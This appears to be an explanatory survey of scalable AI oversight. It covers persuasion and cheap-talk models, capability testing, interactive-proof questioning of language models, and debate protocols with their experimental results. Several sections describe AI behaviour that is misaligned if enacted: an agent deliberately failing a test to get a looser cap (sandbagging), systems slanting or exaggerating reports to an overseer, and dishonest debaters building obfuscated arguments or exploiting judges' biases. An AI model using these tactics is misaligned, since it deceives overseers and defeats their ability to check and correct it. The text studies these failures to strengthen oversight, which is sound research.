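| Judge's clue | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| Right 70% of the time, prosecutor sees it | 60% | 70% |
| Right 70% of the time, hidden from him | 43% | 87% |
| Right 75% of the time, prosecutor sees it | 55% | 75% |
| Right 75% of the time, hidden from him | 44% | 75% |

If the better clue points to guilt, the judge will convict a defendant whose chance of guilt would otherwise be only 25%, so the prosecutor now does best to rely mostly on the clue. After his investigation, she puts the chance of guilt at 25% for nine defendants in ten and at 75% for the tenth. She convicts 37.5% of the first group and all of the second, or 43.75% of defendants overall. She is right no more often than with the clue alone, and the better clue has made her less accurate. Still, hiding a clue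 never hurts her in this example. If the prosecutor sees it, she is exactly as accurate as she would be with the clue alone, and if he doesn't, she can do at least that well by relying on it.

An overseer may also have private standards, such as how sure she needs to be before she acts. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and co-authors, 2017) proves that, for a choice between two actions and under certain linearity assumptions, a sender who asks the receiver about her standards and tailors the evidence to her answer can do no better than one who uses the same investigation for every receiver.

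### When the overseer's own knowledge makes the system say less

In cheap talk, by contrast, an overseer's own information can leave her worse off. Suppose a job needs either 0 or 100 hours, with equal probability. The agent has a test that is right 80% of the time, and it wants 28 hours more than the job needs. If the overseer has no information of her own and believes the agent, she grants 20 hours after a low report and 80 after a high one. An agent with a low reading would like 48 hours. It reports truthfully because 20 hours is 28 too few, while 80 would be 32 too many.

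The result changes if the overseer has her own test, which is right 70% of the time. If she believes the agent's low report, she grants about 10 or 37 hours, depending on her test. If she believes a high report, she grants about 63 or 90. Lying now gains the agent about 53 hours over telling the truth, down from 60. A lie overshoots what the agent wants by only about 25 hours, while the truth still leaves it 28 short, so it would lie. In this case the only equilibrium left is babbling. The overseer has to rely on her test alone, and her average squared error is 2,100. Without the test, the agent would have told the truth and her error would have been 1,600.

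Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, found a similar effect with a perfectly informed expert. The listener can tell only whether the truth is above or below some threshold, and the expert doesn't know where that threshold is. Because the listener has her own information, she reacts less to the advice, and the expert responds by slanting it more. Some listeners end up worse off than if they had known nothing. But in Lai's examples, when the expert's bias is moderate, the chance to become informed is always worth having for a listener who doesn't yet know which threshold she will get.

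Moreno de Barreda gives the listener an unbiased, noisy signal instead, and finds that in many settings it can't make up for the advice she loses, so both sides end up worse off. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* shows that when the possible states are discrete rather than continuous, even a tiny bias can prevent any communication if the receiver is as well informed as the sender. The overseer can't easily fix the problem by sharing what she knows first. Chen (2009) found that a decision maker can't credibly share her information before the expert speaks, so she gains little from a two-way conversation.

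Whether an overseer's private knowledge helps her depends on how the system communicates. Her knowledge can force the system to provide stronger evidence if it has to commit to a source of evidence. But if the system can say anything, her knowledge can make exaggeration safer, because she will discount it.

### How much can persuasion leave for the human?

Real reports usually bear on more than one question. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a human who has to guess a string of n bits. She scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI scores a point whenever she guesses 1, right or wrong. The AI sees the whole string and commits to a rule for reporting it. She knows only the prior and that rule.

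A string of one bit, with a 30% chance of being 1, is equivalent to the prosecutor's case, and the overseer gains nothing from the report. The same is true of longer strings whose bits are independent, because the AI can treat each bit as a separate trial. If the bits are correlated, she can gain, because a message that pushes her towards 1 on one bit may reveal the truth about another.

Let R₀ be her expected score from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI reports in the way that is best for itself, her expected score is at most (n + R₀)/2. She can always expect to get at least half the bits right by guessing, so R₀ is at least n/2 and the bound is at most 3/2 of R₀.

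1. For any bit, the human's point and the AI's point together come to at most 1 plus the bit's true value. This limits their combined score, so the more the AI gets, the less is left for her.
2. The AI can guarantee itself a certain score by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing her both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best method must score at least as much as this one, which limits what is left for her.

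The bound limits how much she can gain but doesn't guarantee any gain. The true maximum is between 39/31 (about 1.26), which a six-bit example achieves, and 3/2. In that example she gets 3.1 bits right on average from the prior and 3.9 with the AI's report, while the AI gets her to guess 1 on five of the six bits. One of its messages leaves her with two possible strings, 100101 and 100110. They agree on the first four bits, so she gets those right. She guesses 1 for both of the last two, and exactly one guess is correct.

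In the model, the AI knows everything and the human has no signal of her own. Yachbes and Tardos leave two cases for future work, one where the AI has only partial knowledge and one where several AIs compete.

### Hidden ability and known bias

So far the receiver has known what the sender wants. Bergemann and colleagues drop this assumption in a model where agents can hide abilities but not fake them. One agent counts as at least as capable as another if it can take every action the other can and its signal is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense.

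The designer commits to rewards or permissions that depend on how the agent does in tests, and the agent then acts. The agent might hide what it can do and then misuse the permissions it gets. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can achieve any achievable outcome with a scheme in which the agent's best choice is to be honest about itself and follow its instructions.

Their example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows when it helps to test an agent's ability. Jobs again need between 0 and 100 hours, but the agent now decides how long to run, up to a cap the overseer sets. Every agent knows how many hours the job needs and wants to add some extra, and a more able agent can run for longer. If an agent adds b hours and has no limit on how long it can run, the best cap is 100 − b, because this equals the average need of the jobs on which the cap takes effect.

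Suppose the more able agent can run for 100 hours and adds 10, while the less able one can run for 80 and adds 30. The overseer would like to cap them at 90 and 70 hours, respectively. A test lets her do as well as if she knew which agent she had, because the less able agent can't pass and the more able one has no reason to fail, since failing would get it a tighter cap. If instead the more able agent adds 30 hours and the less able one adds 10, she would like to cap the more able agent at 70 and let the other run to its limit of 80. But the more able agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. If she thinks the two agents are equally likely, the best she can do is cap both at about 78, as she would without a test.

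Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. Testing works perfectly if bias falls as ability rises, and is futile if bias rises with ability. Ability here means the range of actions an agent can take, since every agent knows the facts, so the example doesn't show when an overseer can get an agent to reveal hidden knowledge. It helps if she can find out the truth later because, according to their analysis, rewards that depend on the true state can draw out all of an agent's information about that state, though not its preferences or abilities.

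Knowing an agent's bias can even make up for not knowing the facts. Suppose the overseer knows that an agent wants to use 10 hours more than a job needs, and that it loses points equal to the square of the gap between the hours it uses and the hours it wants. If she deducts 20 points for every hour it uses, its best choice is exactly the number of hours the job needs, even though she doesn't know that number. Bergemann and colleagues use this method in a model where a weak AI monitor can see a stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but cannot see the facts. If the monitor may also be biased, but the designer knows a limit on its bias, she can restrict it to a menu of reward schedules from which it will always pick the one that makes the stronger agent do what she wants.

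### Questioning a system as an interactive proof

These models assume that the overseer knows a good deal about the system's incentives or strategy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* develops a different approach, in which she asks questions whose answers she can check. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. The verifier picks checks that a false claim is likely to fail however the prover responds.

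For example, suppose a conference organiser wants to check a language model's answer that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, she lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two overlapping sessions. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each correct check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it. The model can't lower that minimum, because it controls neither the list nor the records.

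People make mistakes, so the protocol allows for them. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass. She rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one round to the next, so the score has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. This bound holds whatever the model's aims are and however it adapts its answers. If the claim is true, the guarantee does depend on the model: the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of the chances that the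 model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

Long lists make this impractical. With 100 requirements, a 5% limit on false acceptance and a person who performs 90% of checks correctly, the organiser would need more than 300 passes. With that many chances for error, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim falls to almost zero.

Better checks can make a review feasible. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can multiply by a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In a numerical example with assumed human error rates, the chance of accepting a wrong product is about 3.3% after five such checks. It is up to 6.2% if the person multiplies the matrices directly, because they are more likely to make a mistake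 in the longer calculation.

The overseer needs checks with a known chance of exposing an error, but she doesn't need to be able to produce the model's argument herself. She has to perform the checks reliably even if the model words its answers to confuse her, and her average success rate on ordinary answers isn't enough to show that she can. The method also requires claims that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't cover contested judgements or questions about what people prefer.

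The method's inventors haven't tested it on people. In their simulations, one language model questions another without the method's prescribed checks or scoring rule. On 198 hard science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of the correct first answers from the larger Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the wrong ones. When they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, it fooled Haiku 6% of the time, and 9% when they also told it that its questioner was a smaller model. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. They suggest this may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

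## Can two equally informed debaters protect a judge who knows less?

An overseer who questions a single system has to think of the right checks herself. Debate gives her a second system, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is the main scheme for supervising AI under nested knowledge. Both debaters know the same things, usually because they are copies of one model, and the judge knows less.

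### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave her the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The verdicts serve as the reward during training. Afterwards, people can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which is warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because she follows only the line of argument that the debaters think the choice depends on. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, since Bali was a good enough objection to her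 original answer.

A debater can win by finding one flaw, even if the opponent has made several good points. Neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer. The scheme relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. If that holds, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced her with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, the program can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a system can offer it a solution, it can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a class known as NP. If a second system can object, the program can find out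 whether any proposal survives every objection. Further rounds extend the pattern:

there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a move x₂ such that … the judge says yes.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, this judge can decide every question in PSPACE when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

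Another example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice splits her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
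|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

Alice's two figures must add up to the total she claimed, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong. The judge checks four small sums and then one number. That number is 9, which is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. If she had said six and split it correctly, Bob would have had no wrong figure to challenge. Each round halves the range, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

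The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates with two inputs each, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate is disputed and three more for its inputs and output, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. They prove that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

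### What the guarantee needs

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could follow Alice's lie because he knew the true count for every range. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the largest number in the range, or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 100-digit number. A real opponent could know that method and still be unable to say which half's count is wrong. Bob might also miss a lie if Alice knew a relevant fact that he didn't.

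The judge has to be right about the last step, so she needs some way to check it. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if she never sees the coin. The debaters can show her one pixel of a huge image or one paragraph of a long document, as long as they can't fake it. Debate is therefore better suited to what a system has worked out than to what only the system has observed.

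The judge may not understand the question as a whole. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, and she checks whether its conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept, even though she doesn't know what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could sneak in a step that only looks logical.

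Finally, the guarantee applies at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Training will at best get close to that point, and Irving and colleagues admit they have no solid argument that nearly perfect play would be honest. Training might also cycle, with both debaters learning to be honest and forgetting how to catch lies because there are none to catch, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

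### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

The dishonest debater starts with a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat this with more sub-claims. After enough repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected several false claims to argue from. Neither the dishonest debater nor an equally informed opponent knows which claims are false.

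Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that neither debater can factor. Both know it is not prime from a test that shows a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims must be false, but the opponent can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could would be able to factor the number. A judge might notice that this argument looks odd next to a short proof that the test works. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

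Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 at random gives her a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 950, which is nearly the whole argument.

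A system can therefore know an answer without being able to defend it. Barnes and Christiano compare it to an expert who is rightly 90% confident from long experience but can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are roughly the questions that a single prover could settle by giving the judge a proof to check using random sampling, so the second debater adds much less than it does in the original result.

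### Arguments that don't depend on every step

Later protocols try to give guarantees for debaters with realistic computing power. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and co-authors introduced in 2024, does this for a limited class of problems, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Brown-Cohen and co-authors extended the approach with prover-estimator debate, which avoids obfuscated arguments if a claim has a "stable" decomposition, one in which small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the conclusion. However, that protocol ensures honesty only on average across questions, so it could still fail on some. Bob's winning strategy may also depend in complicated ways on what Alice does, which could make it hard to learn.

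Li and colleagues designed a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a sub-claim for the next round or shows that her case is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

In their example, the judge will accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a 26% chance of finding a lie. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false one could be enough to change the result, and his chance might be just 2%. He can then object that her case is too sensitive, and she loses, even if the claim is true, unless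 she can find less sensitive support for it.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 when Alice lists 66 papers. They show how Bob can calculate the odds of picking each sub-claim so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie. Over d rounds, his chance of picking a lie every time is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching Alice. If every claim split into 99 others, checking the whole tree would require checking 970,299 claims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

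They also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions about how human judgements relate to one another. The number of queries to human judgement needed to find the flaw grows in proportion to ρᵈ. This doesn't conflict with the 23 bits in the cross-examination example, because there Bob already knows where the error is.

In an online comment, Irving adds that stability isn't enough, because Alice must also know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Otherwise, he notes, one could use an algebraic trick to restate a problem so that there was always plenty of independent evidence.

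Many correct arguments are not stable. A program is secure only if none of its parts has a security flaw, so if it has 1,000 parts, a single mistake can make the conclusion false, and ρ is 1,000. Li and colleagues consider the restriction to stable arguments natural, because one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if any one judgement is wrong. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to verify in this way.

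### Does winning debates teach a model the right answers?

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) raised a different objection. The earlier results show that a correct answer has a winning defence, but not that training will produce a model that finds the answer or the defence.

In their model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, and at the start they know only a set of possible ways the judge might decide. A debater whose answer the judge rejects can't be sure whether the answer was wrong or the defence was poor.

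Lechner and colleagues prove that adversarial debaters can never learn some problems of this kind, but cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but they choose their arguments together to learn as much as possible from each verdict. This cooperation may be hard to arrange in practice. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but warned that they could collude by telling lies that agree with each other.

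Wrong verdicts also do more harm in debate than wrong answers do in ordinary learning. When a learner is shown the answers and a small share of them are wrong, it can usually bring its own error rate down to about that share. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If she misjudges k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. These are worst cases, so they don't show that training will usually go this badly.

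*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence from training, with a weaker AI judge supervising a stronger model on mathematics. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the model's accuracy levelled off below what training on automatically checked answers can achieve. The researchers don't have a detailed explanation for this.

Lechner and colleagues also think that an AI's main advantage will more likely be knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned than having more computing power. If so, the PSPACE result covers only part of what the judge lacks.

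### What does the judge's own knowledge contribute?

In the original game, perfect debaters can work out how the judge would rule on any final step. Her knowledge is nested in theirs, so she contributes only a verdict that they can't change. If she knows something relevant that neither debater knows, the debate may never reach it, because the debaters choose which line of argument to follow. Such ignorance causes another problem in Lechner and colleagues' model, where debaters who don't know the judge's standards have to learn them from her verdicts.

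A judge who can check a few facts for herself can do worse than if she could check none. Suppose that a judge with no way to check anything goes by how well each side's reasoning holds together, and picks the honest debater in 90 out of 100 debates. She is then allowed to look up one statement per debate, and she lets the result decide her verdict. Now she picks the honest debater in only 70 debates, the ones where she looks up something the answer depends on. In another 20, she confirms a true but irrelevant detail from the dishonest debater and takes it as a sign that the rest is true. In the last 10, she looks up a statement by the honest debater that is right in substance but loosely worded, such as that a company paid a fine "without complaint". The record lists the payment but contains nothing about complaints, so she counts the statement as false.

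If the debaters argued in the same way as before, an extra check could not hurt a perfectly rational judge, because she could ignore it. The check does harm when the judge gives it too much weight. A dishonest debater can encourage this by filling its case with true details that are easy to look up. With enough checks, the judge could test everything the answer depends on, and the problem would go away.

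Debaters can also exploit mistakes that the judge makes consistently. Suppose she judges 95% of small steps correctly. If her mistakes are random, a majority vote of five such judges who err independently will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if she always accepts a certain kind of false step, a dishonest debater can build an argument that depends on one. The honest debater may know exactly what is happening and still be unable to convince her, and adding four judges who make the same mistake wouldn't help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work by Voudouris and co-authors (2026), which found that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

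The small experiment in the 2018 paper shows how this can happen. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture, and revealed a few pixels to a judge program that couldn't see the rest. The judge's errors were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, because a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9.

People have weaknesses of this kind too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue over who was guilty in detective stories that the judges hadn't read. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Among 369 human judges, these tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was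 right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one tactic. The researchers also kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge, so the shift in ordinary debates might be smaller. But training selects for whatever wins, so a debater could learn to use similar tactics.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. In the paper's experiments, word limits of up to 150 prevented this, but the same limits can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

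Researchers disagree about whether people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

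In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's worry that a sufficiently capable AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. They answer that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, and that the other debater could win by pointing out the attempt. They also argue that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' own abilities would limit what debate can do. Experiments are needed to determine whether people are above that level, and Irving thinks most experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

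## Which knowledge gaps has debate bridged in experiments?

To test debate, researchers need a judge who can't answer the question alone and an answer key to check her verdict against. Some have let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. Others have picked a judge who is less able than the debaters, or one who often starts out believing something false. Debate has helped most reliably when the judge couldn't see the text.

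Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign. In the usual version, that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy represents a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a system has learned to argue for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test, because debate helps an overseer only if it makes her more accurate than she would be without it.

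### When the judge can't read the text

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story, plus one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Short quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but the arguments didn't. Later in 2022, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by the same lead authors, added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes. Judges got 72.2% of the questions right when they saw all the arguments and 74.8% when they saw only the story and the quotations, a difference that was not significant. These judges could skim the story, so the debaters had less to tell them.

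In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Software marked genuine quotations, so the judge had some evidence she could trust, but each round could reveal only about 2% of an average story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

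Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by having them draft each argument 16 times and keeping the most persuasive draft. Human judges were right 60% of the time alone, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same conditions. A model that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed roughly three-fifths of the gap for model judges. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

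Debate's lead over consultancy comes partly from model judges accepting consultants' answers too readily. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in that experiment accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge that rejects only 10 out of 100 accepts at least 40 wrong answers and can't score above 60%.

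Hiding the text also means the judge has to find evidence, and a more capable judge can't easily make up for evidence she hasn't seen. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked model judges to find errors in AI-written text, with or without the source it relied on. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer until it could also read the passages, when it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

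Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. On a second set of texts, they used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a judge finds more errors and falls when it raises more false alarms. The most capable judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-range judge scored 0.336 with it.

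The study by Kumar and colleagues helps explain why a few quotations can be enough, although it didn't involve debate. Judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of a source as with the whole source. However, the researchers picked those passages for their relevance to the claims under review. A dishonest debater will pick the passages that best support a wrong answer, and the judge has to rely on the other debater to supply what is missing.

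A judge without the relevant material can also be worse than no judge. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its work in response to feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions for it. The share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

### When the judge sees everything but is less able

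Future overseers may have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether a system has reasoned correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both this kind of gap and the kind where only the debaters can see an article, using nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only on the tasks with a hidden article, and giving the judge the article worked even better. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage at best.

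Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only the adviser was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices, though slightly more likely to reject right ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model (the proposer) wrote a solution, and another copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Neither setup required a model to argue for an answer it considered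 wrong.

They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
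|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly by making judges better at recognising wrong solutions, though with a simpler prompt the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only half as big. In all three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Since each pairing met both conditions or neither, these results can't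 show which condition matters more.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate outperformed consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new gains, on mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution and no arguments. Consultancy scored lower because the proposer's defence misled the judge, and the judge learned nothing extra from the debate.

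The update also raises doubts about how much the judges' checking achieved. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, despite being told to verify the solution themselves.

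Deferring to a better-informed critic is sensible if the critic is honest, and the critic in this experiment had no incentive to lie. The results therefore support asking a capable model for a second opinion, but the experiment didn't test whether debate protects a judge from a dishonest model. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the method was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they planned to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions.

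### When the judge starts with a belief of her own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)*, human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 on which they already had views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs, so that about half of their judges would start out mistaken. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judge chose between the specific statements again.

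The 507 human judges were split across five versions of the experiment. In the basic debate version, the accuracy of the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, the accuracy of the 80 judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement could have come from judges losing confidence in a wrong answer and picking at random. Its final score of 53 out of 92 isn't far above chance either, since coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Which judges changed their answers is better evidence that they learned something. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had been wrong switched (35%), but only 4 of the 38 who had been right did (11%). After a consultancy, the two groups switched about equally often, at 41% and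 44%. Random guessing would lead both groups to switch at about the same rate, so it could explain the consultancy result but not the debate result.

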